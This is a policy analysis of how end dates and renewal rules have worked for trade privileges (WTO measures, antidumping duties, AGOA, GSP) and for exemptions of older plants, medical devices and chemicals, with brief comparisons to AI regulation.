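Governments have long put end dates on tariffs that protect an industry, on exemptions from general trade rules and on special access to rich countries' markets. Many of these measures fall under agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members normally decide by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. The measures differ most in what has to happen for them to continue. Two that needed consensus to continue have lapsed, while two others are still in force because they continue unless their holder gives them up or others find a way to end them. Where an agency or a legislature decides, some measures have ended and others have stayed.

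### Duties against dumping

A foreign company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than it charges at home. If this injures domestic producers, their government may impose an antidumping duty, an extra tariff on that product from that country. The duty is a privilege for domestic producers because it raises their foreign rivals' costs but not their own. Before 1995 some countries had no procedure for ending these duties. According to the Cato Institute, which opposes most antidumping duties, at the end of 1994 the US still had 32 from before 1980, and nobody had since checked whether the industries still needed them.

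Article 11.3 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement now requires a government to end each anti-dumping duty within five years unless its authorities find that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur.

In the US, the Commerce Department judges whether dumping would recur without the duty, and the US International Trade Commission (USITC), an independent agency, judges whether injury would. The duty ends if either agency's answer is no, according to USITC's *Sunset Reviews*. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Sunset reviews under section 751(c) of the Act*, Commerce announces the review at least 30 days before the duty's fifth anniversary. Domestic producers then have 15 days to say that they want to take part. If none does, Commerce must revoke the duty within 90 days of the announcement.

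If at least one producer responds, both sides have 30 days from the announcement to send in their evidence. Commerce normally holds a full review only if the foreign exporters that respond account for more than half of the product's exports to the US. Otherwise it decides within 120 days on the information it has. A full review takes up to 240 days, or 330 in very complicated cases. The USITC then decides on injury, and if the commissioners split evenly, the duty stays.

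The duty also stays in force while the agencies deliberate. Most decisions come in the sixth year, as Cato points out, and the next five-year period starts only when the USITC decides to continue the duty.

Domestic producers need two findings to keep a duty in place, but Commerce's was very easy to get. Suppose a foreign mill sold 100,000 tonnes of steel a year in the US at $400 a tonne while charging $500 at home. Under its 1998 guidelines, Commerce would normally find dumping likely to recur if the mill kept selling at $400 after the duty began, stopped selling in the US, or raised its price to $500 and sold significantly less. The mill could normally escape that finding only by charging $500 and still selling about 100,000 tonnes, and few customers buy as much after a 25% price rise.

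Cato counted 335 antidumping reviews that the US agencies decided between July 1998 and May 2005. In 80 of them, the duty ended because no domestic producer wanted to keep it. In the other 255, Commerce always found that dumping was likely to recur, but the USITC ended 61 of the duties (24%). Canada and the EU ended a larger share. In cases begun between 1998 and 2004, Canada revoked 40 of the 85 duties it reviewed (47%) and the EU revoked 36 of 82 (44%). Including the 80 uncontested cases raises the US figure to 42%, but that figure isn't comparable with the EU's, because an EU duty lapses without review if no producer requests one.

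USITC's *Five-Year (“Sunset”) Review Status* (2008), the official US count, covers reviews through December 2008, including those of duties against subsidised imports. It shows how much the outcomes of reviews depended on who took part.

| What happened in the review | Duties decided | Duties ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domestic producer responded | 128 | 128 | 100% |
| The USITC held a short review, usually because foreign exporters responded too little | 119 | 5 | 4% |
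| The USITC held a full review | 428 | 154 | 36% |
| All reviews | 675 | 287 | 43% |

The agencies had begun 695 reviews by then, and about 18% of the duties lapsed because no domestic producer responded. The difference between short and full reviews may exaggerate the effect of exporters taking part, since they are more likely to pay for lawyers when they think they can win. Even so, a duty was almost certain to survive if domestic producers took part and exporters did not.

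The reviews continue. In November 2026 the USITC kept duties on steel grating from China and on steel nails from Malaysia, Oman, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam.

### Why producers usually win a contested review

The USITC has to predict what would happen without the duty, and a prediction is hard to refute. Cato gives the example of duties on hot-rolled steel from Brazil, Japan and Russia, which the US imposed in 1999, when Asian demand had collapsed and many American mills were struggling. By 2004 the industry had consolidated, shed much of its pension burden and earned record profits. The USITC still voted four to two in April 2005 to keep the duties.

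The majority and the two dissenters agreed that the industry was doing well. The majority attributed this to unusually high world demand, which it did not expect to last, and concluded that cheap imports would return and the industry would suffer again. The dissenters thought that the industry had changed permanently and that exporters now had other markets with similar prices. Nothing in the record could prove either side wrong, and because the duties stayed, neither prediction was tested.

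*The Enforcement and Revocation Dynamics of Five-Year Reviews in Agricultural Trade* (Chen and Steinbach, 2025) studies imports after reviews, using monthly US data on farm and food products from 1998 to 2019. The decision to keep or end a duty had no clear effect on imports by itself. When the analysis accounted for the size of the duty, imports from the country concerned rose after the duty ended. These results are hard to reconcile, and they cover one sector and concern imports rather than injury, so they don't settle whether the USITC's forecasts are too pessimistic.

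Moore, an economist at George Washington University, called Commerce's reviews "a major disappointment" in 2002 and in 2006 studied what determines the agencies' decisions. Cadot, de Melo and Tumurchudur (2007) tested whether the 1995 agreement made antidumping duties end sooner. They used survival analysis, which estimates how likely a measure is to end at each age. This is a better test than counting revocations, because some duties would have ended without any five-year rule.

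Cato proposed ending every duty after five years without exception, instead of having the agencies predict what would happen without it. Producers could file a new petition on the same day. If they did so within a year, a preliminary finding of injury within 45 days would be enough to restore the old duty while Commerce investigated again. Producers would have to show actual injury or a threat of it, as they did the first time. An industry could suffer for some weeks or months before the duty came back, but the agencies would sometimes see what happens without the duty, which they almost never do now.

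### Renewals that one country can block

The Subsidies Agreement of 1995, another WTO treaty, protected three kinds of subsidy from challenge. Under Article 8, a government could pay up to 75% of the cost of a company's industrial research, support poor regions, or cover up to 20% of the cost of adapting existing plants to new environmental rules. Other members normally could not respond with countervailing duties, which are tariffs that offset a subsidy. Article 31 limited this protection to five years and required a committee of all members to decide, at least 180 days before the end, whether to extend it. The members did not agree to an extension, so the protection lapsed at the end of 1999 and has not returned.

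The subsidies did not become illegal when the exemption ended, but other members could challenge them again. Governments that gave such subsidies therefore had less at stake than, say, a company that would have to withdraw a product. Many poorer countries had little reason to save the exemption, since they could not afford large research subsidies. Article 31 set the same end date for a rule that made subsidies easier to challenge, under which members could presume serious harm from a subsidy worth more than 5% of a product's value, and the two provisions lapsed together.

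The other measure of this kind lasted much longer. In May 1998 WTO ministers agreed not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloads of films or software. This ban, usually called the e-commerce moratorium, favours digital sellers over sellers of physical goods. If a country charges a 10% duty on films on disc, the importer of a $20 disc pays $2 in duty and the seller of a $20 download pays none. According to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the moratorium needed renewal from the start, typically at the ministerial conferences held about every two years.

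Renewing the moratorium was easy at first because it cost little when few products were sold online. It lapsed after the Seattle conference of 1999 and the Cancún conference of 2003 only because those conferences failed over other matters. Ministers renewed it retroactively in 2001, and the WTO's General Council, which acts between conferences, renewed it in 2004.

As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to believe that the moratorium reduced their tariff revenue and limited their freedom to set their own policy. In 2022 a group including India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block the renewal and agreed to it only in the last days of the conference. The ministers then added a sunset clause for the first time, under which the moratorium would expire by 31 March 2024 unless they or the General Council extended it. In 2024 they renewed it until their next conference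 or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, this time without mentioning a further extension.

At the March 2026 ministerial meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the US wanted to make the moratorium permanent but was willing to accept an extension to the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye insisted on the usual two years. India and South Africa had stopped insisting that it expire. The moratorium ended because the countries could not agree on how long it should last, although none of the main participants in the final dispute was asking for it to end.

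Some governments soon began to restore the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions among themselves. Sixty-seven WTO members announced that they would apply, under interim arrangements, an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans these duties between its parties. In a separate statement, a group that had 23 members in May promised the same from 8 May. Türkiye also told the General Council in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension.

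The agreement's status is in dispute, since adding it to the WTO's rules also requires consensus. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported objections in July, when Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements. At the General Council of 5–6 October, the US criticised the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for agreeing to be the agreement's depositary, the official keeper of its documents, and the EU defended her (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026)). The meeting ended without a decision on the lapsed moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

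The expiry has probably changed little for companies so far. Jose does not expect many countries to impose duties soon, because tariffs on downloads are hard to collect. The moratorium was also never enforceable through the WTO's dispute procedure. No member imposed such duties while it lasted, though Indonesia created a tariff category for some digital goods, arguing that the moratorium covered the transmission and not its content. Governments are now free to impose such duties. A retroactive renewal would not be surprising, given the two earlier lapses.

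### Exemptions that continue by default

The WTO's services agreement requires each member to treat all other members' service companies equally. When it took effect in 1995, governments could list exemptions from this duty. The EU, for example, listed its agreements to make films with particular countries. Under an annex, exemptions should not "in principle" last more than ten years. That period ended in 2005, but many exemptions are still in force.

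The drafting explains much of this. The words "in principle" and "should" leave a government free to keep its exemption, and many governments listed theirs as "indefinite". The WTO's services council reviews the exemptions but cannot end one without the holder's consent. The annex requires members to negotiate about them in later trade rounds, but the next round, which began in 2001, has never produced a general agreement on services, so governments have not had to give anything up to keep their exemptions.

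The US exemption for the Jones Act has even firmer protection. This 1920 law reserves shipping between US ports for ships built in the US, a restriction that would otherwise be hard to reconcile with WTO rules against favouring domestic products. A paragraph of the WTO's main agreement on goods exempts such laws if a country passed them before joining the original trade agreement of 1947. The paragraph doesn't mention the US, but the US is the only member that uses it. Like Oklahoma's voting rule of 1910, it uses a date to single out a beneficiary.

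The Jones Act's exemption from trade rules would end if Congress amended the act to make it conflict more with those rules. Congress can avoid that indefinitely, just as a vendor can keep a hiring system exempt under the EU's AI Act by not redesigning it. WTO members were to review the exemption within five years and then every two years, to see whether the conditions that made it necessary still existed. But the exemption continues if members disagree, and ending it through a review would require US agreement.

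Other members have one remedy, in that they may impose proportionate restrictions on the use or sale of ships built in the US. This is a weak threat because American shipyards sell very few merchant ships abroad. A right to retaliate puts pressure on the holder of an exemption only if the holder sells enough in the same market to be hurt.

### Extensions for the asking

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect patents, copyright and trademarks. Article 66.1 gave the least developed countries ten years, until January 2006, before they had to apply most of it. The WTO's intellectual property council must extend the period when one of these countries makes a properly reasoned request. The council has extended it for the whole group three times, to July 2013, July 2021 and July 2034. A separate exemption for medicines runs until 2033.

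Countries that wanted an earlier end could therefore bargain over the length of an extension but had little basis for refusing one. In 2021 the least developed countries asked for the exemption to last as long as a country kept that status, plus twelve more years. They got thirteen years for the whole group. The conditions also became lighter. In 2005 the countries had to ensure that any changes to their laws did not take them further from the agreement's standards, but in 2013 they only expressed their determination to preserve their progress.

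Repeated extension isn't necessarily a failure here. The exemption exists because these countries are poor and have few officials to run a patent system, and most of them were still in that position in 2013 and 2021. A country also loses the exemption when the United Nations takes it off the list of least developed countries, as happened to the Maldives in 2011 and Samoa in 2014. This seems to work better than a fixed date, because removal from the list follows a measurement of income, health and education, while the original date of 2006 was a guess about how long those conditions would last.

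### Congress and duty-free imports from Africa

The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) of 2000 lets eligible countries in sub-Saharan Africa sell most goods in the US without paying the normal tariff. Its legislative history is in the Congressional Research Service's *African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA)* (2026). The programme was to end in September 2008. Congress extended it in 2004 to 2015, and in June 2015 to September 2025. Congress did not extend it again in time, and the programme lapsed.

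On 3 February 2026 President Trump signed a law that revived AGOA until the end of the year and backdated it to the lapse. Importers who had paid duties in between had to request the benefit from the customs authority (Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, *Bless the Trade Down in Africa*). On 1 September the House voted 370 to 48 for a stopgap government funding bill that extended AGOA again (Elimian, 2026, *US-Africa trade pact extended*). Trump signed it the next day, and AGOA now runs to December 2028.

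The latest extension of AGOA changed only its end date, according to BusinessTech's *United States officially extends AGOA for South Africa* (2026). The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaces "2026" with "2028" in several places, among dozens of similar edits for unrelated programmes.

Congress extended the programme twice in 2026 without altering it, although the administration had wanted changes. When the February law passed, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called for a programme that would "demand more from our trading partners" (USTR's *Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer on the Reauthorization* (2026)) and promised to work on it with Congress over the following year. In April his office asked the public for suggestions, and members of Congress had bills to change the eligibility rules. If end dates mainly prompted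 legislators to learn and reconsider, one would expect them to have changed the programme that year. The longer extension of 2015 did add new reviews of whether countries meet the conditions, along with regular reports to Congress.

The lapse and the short extensions still did harm. Imports under AGOA fell from $7.9 billion in 2024 to $5.0 billion in 2025. The Congressional Research Service names two possible causes, uncertainty about renewal and Trump's additional tariffs, which AGOA does not waive. The programme was in force for nine months of 2025, so the lapse can't explain the whole fall. Oge Onubogu of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Elimian that two years do not give African companies the certainty they need to invest. Karp and Perloff's model predicts the same problem, because investment in it depends on future as well as current policy.

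Countries can lose the privilege even when the programme survives, because the president reviews each one every year against conditions such as the rule of law and workers' rights. According to a November 2026 update by the Congressional Research Service, South Africa and Rwanda will lose access in 2027, leaving 31 eligible countries. South Africa was the largest beneficiary in 2025, with about a third of the imports. In September its exporters had two more years of access under the statute, but by November they had lost them.

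### A similar programme that did lapse

Congress also has to renew the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), an older and larger programme that gave 119 developing countries and territories duty-free access for more than 3,500 products. The Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)* (2025) explains that the programme began in 1975 with a ten-year term and that Congress has renewed it 14 times since, usually for two or three years. In 10 of those cases the programme had already expired, and Congress backdated the renewal and the government refunded the duties without interest.

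GSP expired again on 31 December 2020, and Congress has still not renewed it. One reason is a dispute over new conditions on matters such as human rights, digital trade and environmental law. Some think these conditions are overdue, while others fear they would make the programme too burdensome to use. Another reason is that some members of Congress worry about the cost of refunding the duties importers have paid since the lapse, which the programme's supporters estimate at more than $3 billion for 2021 to 2023. Backdated renewals made the earlier lapses harmless, but the refund grows with each year of delay, which makes this lapse harder to end.

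Most earlier lapses had ended in a refund, so importers had good reason to treat the December 2020 expiry date as a formality. But some said they had begun to buy from China instead. Coate and Morris argue that a company values a privilege less once it has adjusted to doing without it, which suggests that fewer importers will campaign for renewal now. How many have switched is unknown.

This comparison covers only two programmes, and AGOA was also cheaper to renew than GSP because it had fewer countries and lower imports. Still, it seems that an extension without changes was easier to attach to a funding law than one that reopened the conditions. People who use an end date to bargain for a stricter privilege may therefore get an unchanged one, or none.

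### Does the renewal rule explain the outcome?

| Measure | What it needs to continue | First planned end | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duties against dumping and subsidies | Findings by two agencies | After five years | 43% of those reviewed by 2008 had ended |
| Shelter for certain subsidies | Consensus | End of 1999 | Ended on time |
| Ban on duties on electronic transmissions | Consensus | Next ministerial conference | Lapsed in March 2026, after nearly 28 years |
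| Exemptions from equal treatment in services | Nothing | 2005, "in principle" | Many in force |
| US exemption for the Jones Act | Nothing | None | In force |
| Patent rules for the least developed countries | A reasoned request | January 2006 | Extended to July 2034 |
| AGOA | An act of Congress | September 2008 | Extended to December 2028 |
| GSP | An act of Congress | 1985 | Lapsed since December 2020 |

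The renewal rule explains the extreme cases fairly well. The privileges that continued by default still exist, as does the one whose holders were entitled to an extension. Both privileges whose renewal a single objection could stop have lapsed. Between these extremes, the rule explains little about the outcome, since AGOA and GSP have the same rule but opposite outcomes.

The rule is also a poor guide to timing. The subsidy shelter and the e-commerce moratorium both needed consensus to be extended, yet the first lasted five years and the second nearly 28. A veto ends a privilege only if a government uses it, and for a long time none objected strongly enough to untaxed downloads to do so. Several outcomes also depended on what else was being negotiated. AGOA was renewed as part of a law that kept the US government open, while the moratorium lapsed in 1999 and 2003 because other talks had collapsed.

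Renewal rules may not determine which measures last, because governments choose the rules, and those with the most at stake may insist on ones that suit them. The US wanted to keep the Jones Act, so it negotiated an exemption that ends only if Congress makes the law less consistent with trade rules. If that exemption had needed consensus every five years, the US might have refused to join the agreement or found another way to protect its shipyards. The power of the government holding an exemption could therefore explain both its renewal rule and whether it lasts.

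The older US duties are the best evidence that the rule itself matters, because the rule changed while the holders stayed the same. When the reviews began in 1998, the US had 309 duties and related agreements from before 1995 to review. Seventy-six of them, about a quarter, ended because no domestic producer responded. Their holders had kept them for years when it took no effort, but did not file a notice to save them. Another 70 ended after the agencies investigated. Nearly half of the duties that came up for a second review between 2004 and 2006 also ended, and 81 stayed in force. However, some of the 309 would have ended under the old system too. Among newer duties reviewed from 2000 to 2008, only 11% ended for lack of a response, probably because companies that had recently paid for a duty still wanted it.

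Trade law's weaker rules have close parallels in AI law. The SANDBOX Act, a US bill on waivers for AI companies, would make renewals nearly automatic, as the patent rule for the least developed countries does, but would allow only four. The EU's AI Act sets end dates for some privileges, and extending them takes a new law, as it does for AGOA. In 2026, Parliament and the Council could each have blocked the postponement of the high-risk rules, but neither did.

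## What happened to older products and plants exempted from new rules?

Lawmakers who exempt older plants and products often set no end date because they expect the old ones to wear out or a regulator to review them later. In the 1970s the US exempted older power plants, medical devices and chemicals without an end date, and all three exemptions lasted for decades. The EU set end dates for older medical devices and for some toxic substances in electronics, but it has moved many of those dates.

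### Power plants that were expected to close

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the EPA set emission limits for new industrial plants and left most existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires companies to get a permit before building a large plant. Large new coal boilers that supplied electricity companies also had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise produce, so in practice each needed a scrubber to wash sulphur out of the exhaust gas. According to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

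A power company's boiler was exempt from the new rules if its construction began before 18 September 1978, unless the owner later modified it in a way that increased emissions. Legislators expected the old boilers to disappear within about 30 years, the normal life of a plant. Senator Howard Baker predicted at a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then more than twenty years old would close within 5 to 20 years. Yet more than 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018. In 2004, 45% of the capacity of large coal units had neither of the main types of equipment for controlling sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006).

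The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air* explains that by the early 1980s owners could refurbish an ageing plant well enough to keep it in regular use. Some would have done so under any rules, but the exemption gave owners an extra reason to refurbish, since it spared them the scrubber that a new boiler required.

### When does a repair make an old plant new?

Owners lost the exemption if they made a "major modification", but not if they did routine maintenance. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes how companies and the EPA fought over the difference almost from the start. In 1988 the EPA decided that Wisconsin Electric's planned overhaul of several coal units was not routine because it would extend their lives. A court upheld this view in 1990. In 1992 the EPA softened its approach with a rule that ignored some increases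 in emissions, such as those caused by growing demand for electricity.

On 3 November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven electricity companies, and the EPA issued an order against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity*). The government alleged that the companies had modified plants without permits over the previous 15 to 20 years. It asked for new pollution controls or immediate closure, and for fines of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The companies replied that they had only replaced worn parts, such as steam tubes, with similar ones. Several eventually settled, including American Electric Power, which agreed in 2007 to install controls worth about $4.6 billion.

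By the late 1980s, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service, and an owner would normally have scrapped them. Instead, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the generating unit. It argued that this work was not a modification because the boilers emitted no more per hour than before.

Suppose an old boiler emits one tonne of sulphur dioxide an hour but breaks down so often that it runs only 4,000 hours a year. If repairs let it run 7,000 hours, its yearly emissions rise from 4,000 to 7,000 tonnes, though its hourly emissions stay the same. In 2007 the Supreme Court allowed the EPA to use the yearly figure. Rabinowitsh (2008), in *Bringing New Source Review Back*, judged that this closed part of the loophole, "at least for now".

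The Bush administration had meanwhile tried to make it easier for owners to keep the exemption. Under a rule of August 2003, replacing equipment would have counted as routine if it cost less than 20% of the plant's value. A court blocked this part of the rule, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, and an appeals court struck it down in 2006 because the statute covers "any physical change" that increases emissions.

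Strict rules on what counts as a modification also have drawbacks. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that would have used less fuel. An EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification, and the company agreed to keep the plant's output at its earlier level. Providers of legacy AI systems may face a similar choice under the AI Act's "significant change" test.

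The EPA is still adjusting the permit rules. Its May 2026 proposal, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, would let companies build the non-emitting parts of a project before they have a permit.

### How much longer did exempt plants run?

In *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue studied 44 privately owned electricity companies from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that regulation raised the average age of the companies' equipment by 3.29 years, or 24.6%. They found no significant effect of this ageing on emissions, and estimated that emissions would have been 34.6% higher without regulation.

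Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, simulated what would have happened if the old boilers had lost their exemption from the limits for new plants. In the model, owners decide each year whether to replace a boiler, add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal. Heutel fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, 87% of which were exempt at the start. If the exemption ends in 1985, owners in the model scrap about 350 more boilers in the first year, and sulphur dioxide emissions in 1995 are 60% lower. The cut is still about 55% if owners cannot switch from coal to other fuels, because they install many more scrubbers.

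These results are compatible because Nelson and colleagues compared the actual rules with no rules, while Heutel compared them with rules that had no exemption. Regulation reduced pollution, but probably by much less than it would have if it had covered old boilers. Nelson and colleagues also tested only whether older equipment pollutes more, but an exempt boiler can pollute more at any age because its owner does not have to clean the exhaust. Heutel's 60% figure comes from simulating a sudden change that no legislature was considering, so it is better evidence of how much the exemption mattered than of what Congress could have achieved.

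In the model, if legislators try to make up for an exemption by making the limits for new boilers 10% stricter, owners scrap fewer exempt boilers, because the exemption is worth more to them. Emissions still fall, by about 10% after ten years, because owners build fewer new coal boilers.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the 2022 study, estimated the exemption's effect on coal boilers while accounting for state sulphur rules. An exempt boiler was 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, less likely to retire in a given year and ran about 1,150 more hours a year. These figures imply a yearly retirement rate of 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. If those rates stayed constant, 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 of the others.

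The cost of the extra pollution is much less certain. The estimate was up to $65 billion a year in the 2022 version and up to $2.5 billion in the 2025 version. Exempt boilers are also hard to compare with others because they are older and smaller. Bialek and colleagues argued in 2022 that this probably leads to an underestimate of the effect on retirement, since older technology should retire sooner. The estimate of that effect rose from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points between the two versions, so its direction seems fairly secure.

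Coysh and colleagues (2020), in *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, studied coal units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012 and also found that units retired later where the rules for old and new plants differed more. The effect may not hold in every industry. Heutel cites a study of commercial printers and paint makers that found no significant difference in the age of equipment between US states with and without such exemptions.

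### Did owners neglect plants to keep them exempt?

Electricity companies complained that strict enforcement would stop them from maintaining old plants. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, tested this by examining whether coal plant owners who risked losing an exemption behaved differently during the lawsuits. Their 2006 draft covered 329 plants and used plants that already had scrubbers for comparison, since their owners had little to lose.

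They found that enforcement reduced investment at the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. In the draft, they estimated the fall in capital spending at 6.1% between 1998 and 2002 and ruled out even a 1% loss of fuel efficiency. Most of their other calculations showed no statistically significant fall in capital spending, so the size of the effect is doubtful. The companies' warnings about efficiency look exaggerated, at least over these few years.

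Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, used each plant's past emissions and investments to estimate how likely it was to face a lawsuit. Shortly before the government sued, emissions fell by about 10% at plants with a clearly higher risk, so owners seem to have responded to the threat before any court had ruled. Bushnell and Wolfram found no such fall, but they grouped plants by whether they had scrubbers rather than by their risk of a lawsuit.

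Congress also reduced the exemption's value without repealing it. From 1995, the largest coal plants needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, whatever their age, and from 2000 almost all the others did too. Old boilers still needed no scrubbers, but polluting now had a price, and many owners switched to cleaner coal. Bialek and colleagues also found that the exemption had weaker effects in states with strict sulphur limits of their own. The exemption continued to delay retirements despite all the later rules.

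### New devices with an old exemption

The US law on medical devices, passed on 28 May 1976, divided devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class III devices, the riskiest, must normally show that a device is safe and effective to get full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But Congress did not want to take existing devices off the market, so makers of class III types already on sale could keep selling them until the FDA called for applications for that type. They would then have at least 90 days to apply.

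This exemption also let makers sell a new device of an old type if the FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. In a 1996 case the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 on a 510(k) review. Including new products made sense, because makers of old devices would otherwise have had a lasting advantage over rivals who needed full approval.

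However, the older device in the comparison can date from after 1976. A maker can compare its implant with one from 2005, whose maker compared it with one from 1995, and so on back to a device that the FDA never fully reviewed. Even if each implant differs only slightly from the one before it, the newest may have little in common with the oldest.

Congress expected the FDA to work through the old class III device types one by one. It had not finished many of them by 1990, so Congress ordered the agency to collect safety information on them by December 1995 and then either move each type to a lower class or require full approval. Congress set no consequence for delay, so makers kept using the lighter route if the FDA did nothing.

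*Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that twenty old class III device types could still use the lighter route in October 2008. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices through that route and granted full approval to about 170 original applications. GAO recommended that the FDA deal with the remaining types quickly. The campaign group Public Citizen pointed out that the FDA agreed that the task was important but gave no time frame, and concluded that it was not a priority.

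Metal-on-metal hip implants were among the types for which the FDA did not yet require a full review. In 2010 DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, recalled two hip implants after too many patients needed a second operation. About 93,000 people had received them. The FDA had cleared one of the two, the ASR XL, through the 510(k) route. A full review might have missed the problem, but it would normally have required the maker to test the implant in patients first.

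In 2012 Congress let the FDA settle the remaining types by a simpler kind of order, and the agency settled most of them over the following years. In February 2016 it required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, almost forty years after the original law.

### About 62,000 chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act, also from 1976, required companies to notify the EPA before they made a new chemical, but they could go on making and selling the roughly 62,000 substances already in use. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* notes that the law did not specifically require the agency to review existing chemicals. The old power plants were supposed to close and the FDA was supposed to review the old devices, but the exemption for chemicals had no planned end.

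The EPA could restrict an existing chemical if it proved the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. To order tests, it first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it, which was hard without tests. By 2005 it had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals. In 1989 it banned most uses of asbestos, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. The EPA did not attempt a comparable ban again under the old law. In the 40 years before Congress reformed the act, it regulated less than 1% of existing chemicals, according to the UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment's *EPA's failure to properly implement TSCA puts lives at risk*.

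In 2016 Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement, gave the EPA its first enforceable deadlines for existing chemicals and let it charge industry fees to help pay for the work (Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*). The agency must always be evaluating at least 20 high-priority chemicals, and has three years for each, or three and a half with an extension. At that minimum pace, evaluating all 62,000 would take about 10,000 years. Many are no longer on the market or are of little concern, and the EPA can set low-priority chemicals aside, but most existing chemicals will still keep their exemption for a long time.

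The EPA has had trouble meeting even these deadlines. In a report on the reform, GAO warned that the agency would probably keep struggling to recruit and retain the staff it needed unless it planned better. But the deadlines have led to restrictions that the old law did not produce. In 2024, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported, and most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers.

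### Europe's extension with conditions

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is the closest parallel to the AI Act. Makers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has appointed to check products, and technical standards help them show that they comply. A maker with a certificate under the older EU rules could keep selling an existing device, which the EU calls a "legacy device", until May 2024 at the latest, as long as it did not significantly change the device's design or purpose.

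The EU has postponed parts of the regulation, and of a sister regulation on diagnostic tests, several times.

| When | What the EU postponed | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Certificates for some simple devices that had not needed them before | May 2020 | May 2024 |
| April 2020 | The start of the device regulation, because of COVID-19 | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| January 2022 | Most duties for existing diagnostic tests | May 2022 | May 2025 to May 2027, by risk |
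| March 2023 | The end date for legacy devices | May 2024 | December 2027 or December 2028, by risk |
| June 2024 | The end dates for existing diagnostic tests | May 2025 to May 2027 | December 2027 to December 2029, by risk |

By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the device regulation and issued about 2,000 certificates. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the older rules were still valid, and about 17,000 of them would expire in the first five months of 2024. The EU extended the deadline because it saw an imminent risk of shortages, according to ANMDMR (2023), Romania's medicines and devices agency. Hospitals could not do without thousands of devices, so much of the harm from a strict deadline would have fallen on the public.

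The EU gave the extra time only to makers that met two deadlines. By 26 May 2024, a maker had to set up a quality management system that met the new rules and formally apply to a notified body for its device. By 26 September 2024, the maker and the notified body had to sign a contract. Riskier devices, such as most implants, got until 31 December 2027, and the others until 31 December 2028 (DQS). Casus Consulting's *Regulation 2023/607 Published* (2023) explains that a device no longer qualified for the extension if its maker did not apply in time.

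The original deadline stayed in force for companies that had not begun to comply. Suppose two companies make the same reusable surgical instrument under certificates from the older rules. One applied in April 2024, signed a contract that summer and may sell its existing model until the end of 2028 if it meets the other conditions. The other did nothing and had to stop supplying its model in May 2024.

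The application deadline came three and a half to four and a half years before the new end dates, which gave makers a reason to start early. It also means that if devices are at risk of disappearing again in 2027, officials can find out whether makers sent incomplete files or notified bodies were too slow. In 2022, officials could see mainly that there were too few certificates.

One weakness is that a maker could have submitted a thin application in May 2024 and done little since. BSI, a notified body, says that a maker with a serious unresolved breach of the conditions cannot keep placing the device on the market, but this depends on how closely the notified body checks. Another weakness is that the EU abolished the "sell-off" date, after which distributors would have had to stop selling legacy devices that makers had already supplied. The first of the new end dates is still a year away,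 so it is too early to say whether the EU will keep them.

Makers of legacy devices must already follow the new requirements for monitoring devices in use, reporting incidents and registering products, according to Mondaq. The AI Act puts no such duties on legacy high-risk systems in private use. The condition of applying to a notified body would need adapting for AI, since a provider of hiring software assesses its own system.

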